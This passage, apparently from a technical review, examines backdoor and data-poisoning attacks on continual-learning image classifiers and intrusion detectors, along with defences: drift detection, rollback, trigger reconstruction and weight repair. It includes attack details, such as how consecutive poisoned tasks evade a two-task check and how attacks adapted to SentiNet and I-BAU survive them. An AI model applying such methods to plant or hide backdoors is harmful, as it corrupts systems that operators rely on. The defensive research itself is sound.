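Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, tested whether triggers survive this process. They trained generators on MNIST digits with one of two kinds of trigger, a white square in the corner or a pattern that varied from image to image. The square appeared in almost the same share of generated images as training images. The varying pattern mostly disappeared. When 90% of the training images contained it, about 40% of the generated images did.

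The researchers then trained a new classifier only on generated images. The original training data had contained 25% poisoned images. The ASR was zero with the varying pattern but 100% with the square, so a backdoor can pass from one model to another without anyone storing a poisoned sample.

In that second result, the generator dropped the pattern but kept the false labels, so the learner trained on images of one digit labelled as another. The attack could still work, because Kang and colleagues wanted to make the learner forget earlier tasks, which required no trigger at test time. In an experiment with five tasks of two digits each, accuracy on the current task stayed near 100%, while accuracy on earlier tasks fell to about 25%. When the poisoned share was 5%, accuracy on earlier tasks stayed above 70% in one test but fell to 35% in another, in which the attacker had prepared the poison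 with a different type of network from the learner's.

Filtering the generated images with a standard outlier detector helped only a little. Kang and colleagues found that accuracy on earlier tasks still fell below 50%, even when they set the detector to remove about as many images as the attacker had poisoned. A person might do better, since many of the images labelled "1" were visibly other digits.

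A defender who finds no trigger in generated images cannot conclude that the original data was clean. A classifier trained on the originals may still have a backdoor, even if the generator no longer produces its trigger.

### The 2026 papers on connected devices

Three papers from 2026 discuss backdoors in continual learners for networks of sensors and other connected devices. These learners often store old samples on small local computers, and operators may run them for years without retraining from scratch.

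Tim and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, argue that replay is especially dangerous in contrastive learning, which Self-Purified Replay uses. Contrastive learning trains a network to place similar samples close together in feature space. Replaying a poisoned sample ordinarily reinforces the link between a trigger and a label. In contrastive learning, they argue, it also pulls some samples towards the poisoned one and pushes others away, which could distort the features that later tasks rely on.

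This is plausible, but the paper classifies attacks and presents arguments without reporting any measurements. Its comparison of learning methods rates the amplification from replay as "strong" for contrastive continual learning but gives no figure. To test the claim, researchers would have to poison learners that differ only in whether they use replay, then compare their ASRs over time.

*Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (Salish and Kuniyilh, 2026) reports an experiment on records of normal and malicious network traffic. The attacker wanted the model to classify malicious traffic as normal. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.94 on clean data without poisoning and 0.87 to 0.93 with it. When the attacker had poisoned 20% of the normal training traffic, the score on triggered data was about 0.7.

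This suggests that the attack had some effect, but an F1 score cannot be compared with an ASR because it does not give the share of triggered attacks that the model classified as normal. Salish and Kuniyilh write that replay effectively retrains a backdoor at each update, but their experiment did not test this because the learner had no replay buffer. It instead used synaptic intelligence, which, like EWC, penalises changes to important weights. They also did not compare the learner with one trained on all the data at once, which would be necessary to show that continual learning makes a backdoor stronger.

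*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin et al., 2026) studies an attacker who can alter the buffer itself, either by changing the labels of stored samples or by adding a trigger to some of them. This attacker is more powerful than one who only contributes data, because they don't depend on the selection rule to get their samples into the buffer. An operator could guard against this by protecting the stored samples from changes, but that would not keep out poison that arrived through the stream.

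The network data in this study also shows that a buffer may contain very little from a rare class. Ariffin et al. store between 1% and 10% of each class. The training data includes 523,263 records of normal traffic but only seven of an attack called Heartbleed. At 10%, the buffer has room for about 52,000 normal records, while a tenth of the Heartbleed records is less than one.

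## Can a poisoned update be detected and undone afterwards?

If a filter misses some poisoned samples, the operator may still notice that the resulting update is abnormal. If they saved a checkpoint before the update, they can roll back to the old weights. But if they discover the backdoor months later, rollback also erases everything the model has learned since the update. The alternative is to repair the current weights, usually without the data used to train them.

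### Comparing a model before and after a task

Pawlak and colleagues propose a procedure that checks each task after the learner has trained on it:

1. Save the weights before the task begins.
2. Train on the task.
3. Run the task's data through the old and new versions of the model. For each version, average the activations in every layer over all the samples.
4. For each layer, calculate the distance between the old average and the new one.
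5. Combine these distances into one value. If it exceeds a threshold, restore the saved weights and skip the task.

To combine the distances, they add them up layer by layer and measure the angle β at which the total rises from the first layer to the last. If v₁ to v_L are the distances for L evenly spaced layers, this amounts to

tan β = (v₂ + v₃ + … + v_L) / (L − 1)

The test therefore measures how much the layers after the first have changed on average. To set the threshold, the operator trains on one early task several times with different random seeds and calculates the angle for each run. The procedure needs no data from earlier tasks, but it assumes that this early task is clean. If that task is poisoned, the threshold may be too high to detect later attacks.

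The test used CIFAR-100 tasks of ten classes each. The attacker blurred the training images of either all ten classes or only five. The results depended on how the operator turned the angles from the early task into a threshold:

| Threshold | Clean tasks wrongly flagged | Attacks on all ten classes detected | Attacks on five classes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest angle | 2% | 80% | 60% |
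| 90th percentile | 2% | 85% | 70% |
| Highest angle minus the interquartile range | 9% | 95% | 70% |
| 75th percentile | 20% | 95% | 80% |

With the highest angle as the threshold, the method classified 92.3% of tasks correctly in the test with ten blurred classes and 86.2% in the test with five. These results fit a test in which about 31% of tasks were poisoned, such as 20 out of 65, not the 8% that Pawlak and colleagues report. At 31%, a detector that called every task clean would have been right 69% of the time, much less often than the method was. About 94% of the method's alarms were correct in the first test and 92% in the second.

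If only 8% of tasks were poisoned, calling every task clean would be right 92% of the time, and the share of alarms that were correct would fall to about 76% and 70%. The last two figures are uncertain because they depend on what appears to be a single false alarm among 45 clean tasks. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 12%, in which case only about a third of alarms would be correct.

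### What a rollback costs

A false alarm makes the learner skip a clean task and never learn its classes. After a correct alarm, the learner also misses the poisoned task's classes unless the operator can clean the task's data or collect new data.

The results of Pawlak and colleagues allow an estimate of this loss. In one CIFAR-100 experiment with six tasks, the learner's average final accuracy was 48.8% without an attack and 39.1% when the attacker blurred the whole fourth task. Suppose the learner had rolled back and skipped that task, then done as well on the other five as it did without an attack. Its average on those five would have been 46.2% instead of 37.8%, but it would have scored zero on the skipped task, so its average over all six would have been 38.5%, slightly lower than with no defence.

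Rollback makes more sense against a backdoor, which can cause serious harm even if average accuracy stays the same. But this detector was not tested on backdoors, and it seems poorly suited to them. If 1% of a task's samples are poisoned, they make up only 1% of each layer's average, so even a large change in their activations would hardly affect that average.

A replay buffer can reduce the damage from this kind of attack without a rollback. Pawlak and colleagues tested simple replay with a buffer of 2,000 images and found that blurring one CIFAR-10 task changed accuracy on the other tasks by less than one percentage point. However, they point out that their setup guaranteed a clean buffer, because the attacker could poison only the current task.

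### A theory of poisoned tasks

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) examines when a learner can recover from poisoning. It covers learners that penalise changes to the weights, as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does. The attacker poisons K of T tasks, and the average squared size of the changes to a task's data can be at most M. An attack is "shifted" if its changes push the data in a consistent direction and "non-shifted" if they average to zero.

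The results describe what happens as the number of tasks grows:

| Tasks poisoned | Size of each attack | Type | Can the learner converge on the correct model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share of the stream | Limited | Shifted | No guarantee is possible |
| A constant share of the stream | Grows at least as fast as T | Either | No guarantee is possible |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Either | Yes, with a check of consecutive tasks |
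| A constant share of the stream | Limited | Non-shifted | Yes |

Here "limited" means M grows more slowly than T. The negative results mean that in some cases no penalty works.

Hu and Duan prove the first result with a learner that estimates a single number, w*. Each task t provides a noisy measurement yₜ, and the learner combines it with its previous estimate:

wₜ = c·wₜ₋₁ + (1 − c)·yₜ

The value of c, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old estimate the learner keeps. (The proof also allows c to change from task to task.) Suppose the attacker adds Δ to every measurement. If the initial error is e, the expected error after t tasks is

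Δ + cᵗ(e − Δ)

As t grows, the learner corrects its initial error but ends up wrong by Δ. If c is 1, the poison has no effect, but the learner never learns anything. The penalty cannot distinguish poisoned measurements from correct ones, so any setting that lets the learner update on correct measurements also lets it update on poisoned ones.

Non-shifted poison partly cancels out. If the attacker adds independent noise with variance M to each of T tasks, the noise in a simple average has variance M/T. As T grows, this variance goes to zero if M is bounded, but not if M grows in proportion to T. For bounded attacks, Hu and Duan derive penalties that make the learner less sensitive to the features an attacker would target, so that it converges faster.

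### Checking two tasks at a time

When a fixed number of tasks are poisoned, Hu and Duan propose finding them by comparing consecutive updates. A large update alone does not identify a poisoned task, because it could also come from a clean task that corrects the effects of earlier poison.

The single-number learner shows how their score removes this ambiguity. It subtracts part of the previous update from the current one:

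(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − c(wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂) = (1 − c)(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

The older estimate wₜ₋₂ cancels out, leaving only the difference between the two latest tasks. The full method does something similar with all the model's weights. If the score is much higher than the recent average, the learner returns to the weights from before both tasks, because either one could be the poisoned one. Each alarm can therefore erase what the learner gained from a clean task along with the effects of the poisoned one.

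The formula also suggests a weakness. If an attacker poisons several tasks in a row in the same way, the tasks' measurements agree, so the score is high only at the beginning and end of the series.

Hu and Duan prove that the final error is at most on the order of K²/T for a given probability of false alarms. Twice as many poisoned tasks therefore require a stream four times as long to reach the same bound. The proof assumes that:

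- the model is linear, and the same correct model fits every task;
- the attacker changes only the labels;
- the number of poisoned tasks does not grow with the stream;
- for every direction in feature space, a constant share of the tasks contains information about it.

The method also identified all ten poisoned tasks out of 100 in tests on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One of these tests used a non-linear network trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked learner.

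These conditions favoured the method. Each task was a random selection of 500 images from the same data set, so clean tasks resembled one another. In a stream where each task has new classes, neighbouring tasks differ even without an attack. The attack was also easy to detect. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 features of every training sample in a poisoned task.

In the same study, iCaRL, a replay method that stores past samples, did better than EWC when a few tasks were poisoned, because its clean samples limited the effect of each attack. It did much worse than EWC when the attacker could poison every task.

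The full method stores 3p² + 2p numbers for a model with p weights. At four bytes per number, a network with 11 million weights would need about 1.5 petabytes. Hu and Duan therefore suggest keeping only the diagonal of each matrix, as they did in their CIFAR-10 test. This would reduce the total to roughly 220 megabytes.

### Does the theory apply to backdoors?

The theory is about attacks that make a model less accurate overall, and low average error does not rule out a backdoor.

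The convergence proof shows that the weights approach the correct ones if the data contains information about every direction in feature space. In a linear model, this would remove any backdoor. But a trigger can use a direction in which clean data hardly varies. Clean tasks then provide little evidence about how the model should respond to the trigger, so they cannot correct what it learned from the poison. The assumption that attackers change only labels also excludes attacks that add a trigger to the input.

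The negative result is more relevant. If poison keeps arriving in a constant share of tasks, a learner cannot rely on a penalty on weight changes to protect it, however long the stream runs. It also needs a way to tell poisoned data from clean data, such as a trusted set.

### When did the backdoor enter?

Checkpoints are useful even when nobody notices the attack at the time. Once the operator has an input with the trigger, they can test it on saved checkpoints to find the first one that gives the wrong output, without any training data. If the trigger keeps working in every later checkpoint, a binary search through 1,000 checkpoints takes about ten tests.

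A model may train on poisoned samples for many rounds before its backdoor works. If an attack needs 50 poisoned samples and one gets through every two rounds on average, poisoning begins about 100 rounds before the trigger works. Rolling back to the last version without a working backdoor would leave a model that has already trained on almost enough poisoned samples for the attack to succeed. The operator should also look for gradual changes, such as a rise in the probability that the model gives to the target label.

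Keeping every checkpoint may be impractical for a model that changes often. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can get a new version every five hours, or 144 versions in 30 days. The operator could instead keep versions that are roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on updates old. Eleven checkpoints would then cover about 1,000 updates. The gaps between checkpoints grow with age, so undoing an older attack would erase more clean learning than necessary.

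Even with perfect records, rollback becomes less useful over time. If a backdoor entered in the third of twenty tasks, the operator would have to discard what the model learned from the last eighteen tasks to remove it, and most of the data needed to relearn them would be gone.

### Reconstructing a trigger

If the operator suspects a backdoor but has no example of the trigger, they can try to reconstruct it from the model. Neural Cleanse does this by looking for a small change that makes the model give the same label to many different images. For each possible target label y, it looks for a mask m, which determines where to change an image, and a pattern p, which determines what to put there. A changed image is

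x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

and the method minimises

(average loss on the changed images with label y) + λ‖m‖₁

The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the mask small. For most labels, the method has to change a large part of the image. If one label requires a much smaller mask than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor.

This approach suits a streaming learner because it needs the weights and some clean images, not the poisoned samples. Images from the current task may be enough if the trigger works on any image. But if it works only on stop signs, the operator needs pictures of stop signs, which may have been discarded several tasks ago. The method also takes more computation as the learner adds classes, because it has to search for a trigger for each one.

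Neural Cleanse assumes that a small, fixed pattern activates the backdoor, so a trigger that varies between images or covers the whole image can be harder to find. Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two other detectors on poisoned models. The detectors found backdoors from the BadNets and AdvDoor attacks in several types of network, but missed successful attacks with Narcissus, the clean-label attack whose trigger resembles natural features of the target class. The test included only poisoned models, so it does not show how often the detectors raise false alarms.

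If the reconstruction succeeds, the operator can search a replay buffer for the trigger, block inputs that contain it, or test old checkpoints to find out when it began to work. However, a pattern that the model learned from clean data could also look like a trigger. The old checkpoints would then show when the model learned the association, but not whether anyone planted it.

SentiNet looks for a trigger in an individual input. It finds the region that most influenced the model's prediction and pastes it onto other images. If the model then gives those images the same label as the original input, the region probably contains a trigger. The operator needs the model, the suspicious input and some other images, but no old training data. SentiNet can block an attack while the model is in use, but it does not repair the model.

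### Repairing the weights

The simplest repair is fine-tuning on clean data, which removed some backdoors almost completely in the experiments described earlier but barely weakened others.

A reconstructed trigger makes the repair more direct. The operator adds it to clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on these images so that it learns to ignore the trigger. This does not require the original poisoned samples, but it works only if the reconstruction is close enough to the real trigger.

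I-BAU does not reconstruct the trigger as a separate step. It alternates between finding a change that causes the model to make mistakes and training the model to resist it. Its aim can be written as

min over θ, max over δ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and L for the loss on n clean, labelled samples. The change δ is the same for every sample and has a limited size. I-BAU does not need to know the target label, but a trigger that replaces part of an image or varies between images may not match this description well.

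Neural attention distillation (NAD) is another repair method. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and then trains the original to imitate how the copy's layers respond. Abad and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-100 and report these averages:

| Share of training set poisoned | I-BAU: clean accuracy / ASR | NAD: clean accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39.6% / – | 68.3% / – |
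| 0.5% | 39.4% / 24.6% | 65.1% / 32.0% |
| 1% | 40.2% / 24.6% | 64.5% / 33.2% |
| 5% | 38.6% / 25.9% | 61.8% / 20.5% |
| 20% | 38.2% / 26.2% | 62.1% / 25.0% |

I-BAU reduced accuracy by about the same amount whether or not there was a backdoor. In the same tests without an attack, a defence that screens inputs had a clean accuracy of 82.4%, so I-BAU may have roughly halved the model's accuracy. On ImageNet-1K, both I-BAU and NAD severely reduced accuracy. Both used default settings, so better settings might have reduced it less.

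Guo and colleagues tested SentiNet and I-BAU on a continual learner. They used the attack in which the attacker controls the training of a single task, and adapted it to each defence in advance. The learner was trained on Split CIFAR-10 with learning without forgetting (LwF):

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 90% |
| SentiNet | 81% | 89.5% |
| I-BAU | 79% | 88% |

Neither defence had much effect, so an operator who suspects a compromised supplier should not assume that a standard repair has worked. The defences might still work against an attacker who can only contribute data, since the attacker here had much more control and knew which defences to expect.

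### Repair can damage old tasks

Removing a backdoor means making the model forget it. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, connects backdoor removal to catastrophic forgetting in its title. The difficulty for a streaming learner is to forget the backdoor without forgetting old tasks.

A repair makes the model worse at an old task if the repair gradient opposes the gradient of the loss on that task. The operator can calculate the repair gradient from current data, but needs samples from the old task to calculate that task's gradient.

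EWC's penalty helps only partly, because it may also preserve the backdoor if the old task was poisoned. Abad and colleagues note that research on backdoor defences usually assumes the defender has clean held-out data. Most continual learners have no such data for old tasks unless the operator has deliberately kept some.

The damage is easier to estimate when the classifier consists of a frozen extractor and one linear output layer with weights W. Let Q be the average of xxᵀ over all past feature vectors, which the learner can keep as a running statistic. If a repair changes the weights by ΔW, the average squared change in the outputs on past data is

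Tr(ΔW Q ΔWᵀ)

The operator can therefore calculate this without having any of the past samples.

Suppose the trigger adds a vector u to the features of any input. If Q is invertible, the repair that makes the layer ignore u with the least change to past outputs is

ΔW = −W u uᵀQ⁻¹ / (uᵀQ⁻¹u)

and the average squared change is

‖Wu‖² / (uᵀQ⁻¹u)

For example, suppose the trigger shifts the features by 3 units in a direction that is uncorrelated with the others, and past features have an average squared value of 1 in that direction. The repair then changes past outputs, and the average squared change is one ninth of the trigger's squared effect. If the average squared value is only 0.01, the fraction falls to about one thousandth. A trigger that clean data rarely resembles can therefore be removed with little change to past outputs, but removing one that resembles a natural feature changes them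 much more.

This calculation is for a simple model and has not been tested as a defence. The operator would have to estimate u, perhaps by adding a reconstructed trigger to current images and measuring how the features change. A change in the outputs does not directly measure how many predictions become wrong. Like other uses of running statistics, the formula requires the extractor to stay frozen.

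### Which records should an operator keep?

An operator who must discard most training data can still keep smaller records that would help after an attack. The storage estimates below assume a stream of one million images in 100 classes, a model with 11 million weights and a frozen extractor that computes 512 features. Each uncompressed image takes about 150 kilobytes.

| Record | What it allows | Approximate storage | Main privacy risk |
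|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Rollback, and tests of when a trigger began to work | 0.5 GB for 11 versions | Old weights may contain memorised training data |
| Source identifiers and arrival times | A list of who contributed to a suspicious window | 16 MB at 16 bytes per image | They link people to their contributions |
| Hashes, which are short fingerprints of files | Checks of whether an exact file was in the stream | 32 MB at 32 bytes per image | Someone may be able to guess simple content and confirm it |
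| Feature statistics for each class | Scores for later samples, and estimates of repair damage in a linear layer | 53 MB for one set | Statistics from very few samples can reveal individual ones |
| A random 1% of the images | Tests on old classes, and some data for repair | 1.5 GB | The operator keeps the original content |

Storing any of these costs little at this scale, so privacy is usually the main constraint. The European storage-limitation rule covers any record that identifies a person, not just original samples. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but the records may still be personal data if the operator can link the codes to people.

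Checkpoints and source identifiers are more useful together. Suppose the operator knows the trigger, tests it on the checkpoints, and finds three updates after which its success rate jumped, which suggests that each included poison. If there are 1,000 contributors and each takes part in a random 10% of updates, we would expect only about one innocent contributor to appear in all three. This could narrow the search, but an attacker could avoid it by using a different account each time. The overlap is also only circumstantial evidence.

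If the operator kept hashes of past files and contributors still have the files, the operator could request those from a suspicious window and use the hashes to confirm that they are the originals. A forensic method could then examine at least part of the missing data. However, an attacker might refuse to cooperate, and an ordinary cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, so resaving an image in another format would prevent a match. Someone with the hashes could also recover short or predictable content, such as phone numbers, by trying every possibility. The operator can reduce this risk by using a secret key to compute the hashes.

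Keeping separate feature statistics for each month, to investigate changes over time, would take about 630 megabytes a year for 100 classes.

Testing on a small set of samples is the most direct way to check whether a repair has damaged an old task. With 100 test images for a class and an accuracy of about 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the operator could notice only a large loss. With 1,000 images across ten classes, the standard error for overall accuracy is about 1 point.

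An operator could commission photographs for each new class, with permission to keep them, instead of taking these samples from users. This would avoid much of the privacy problem.
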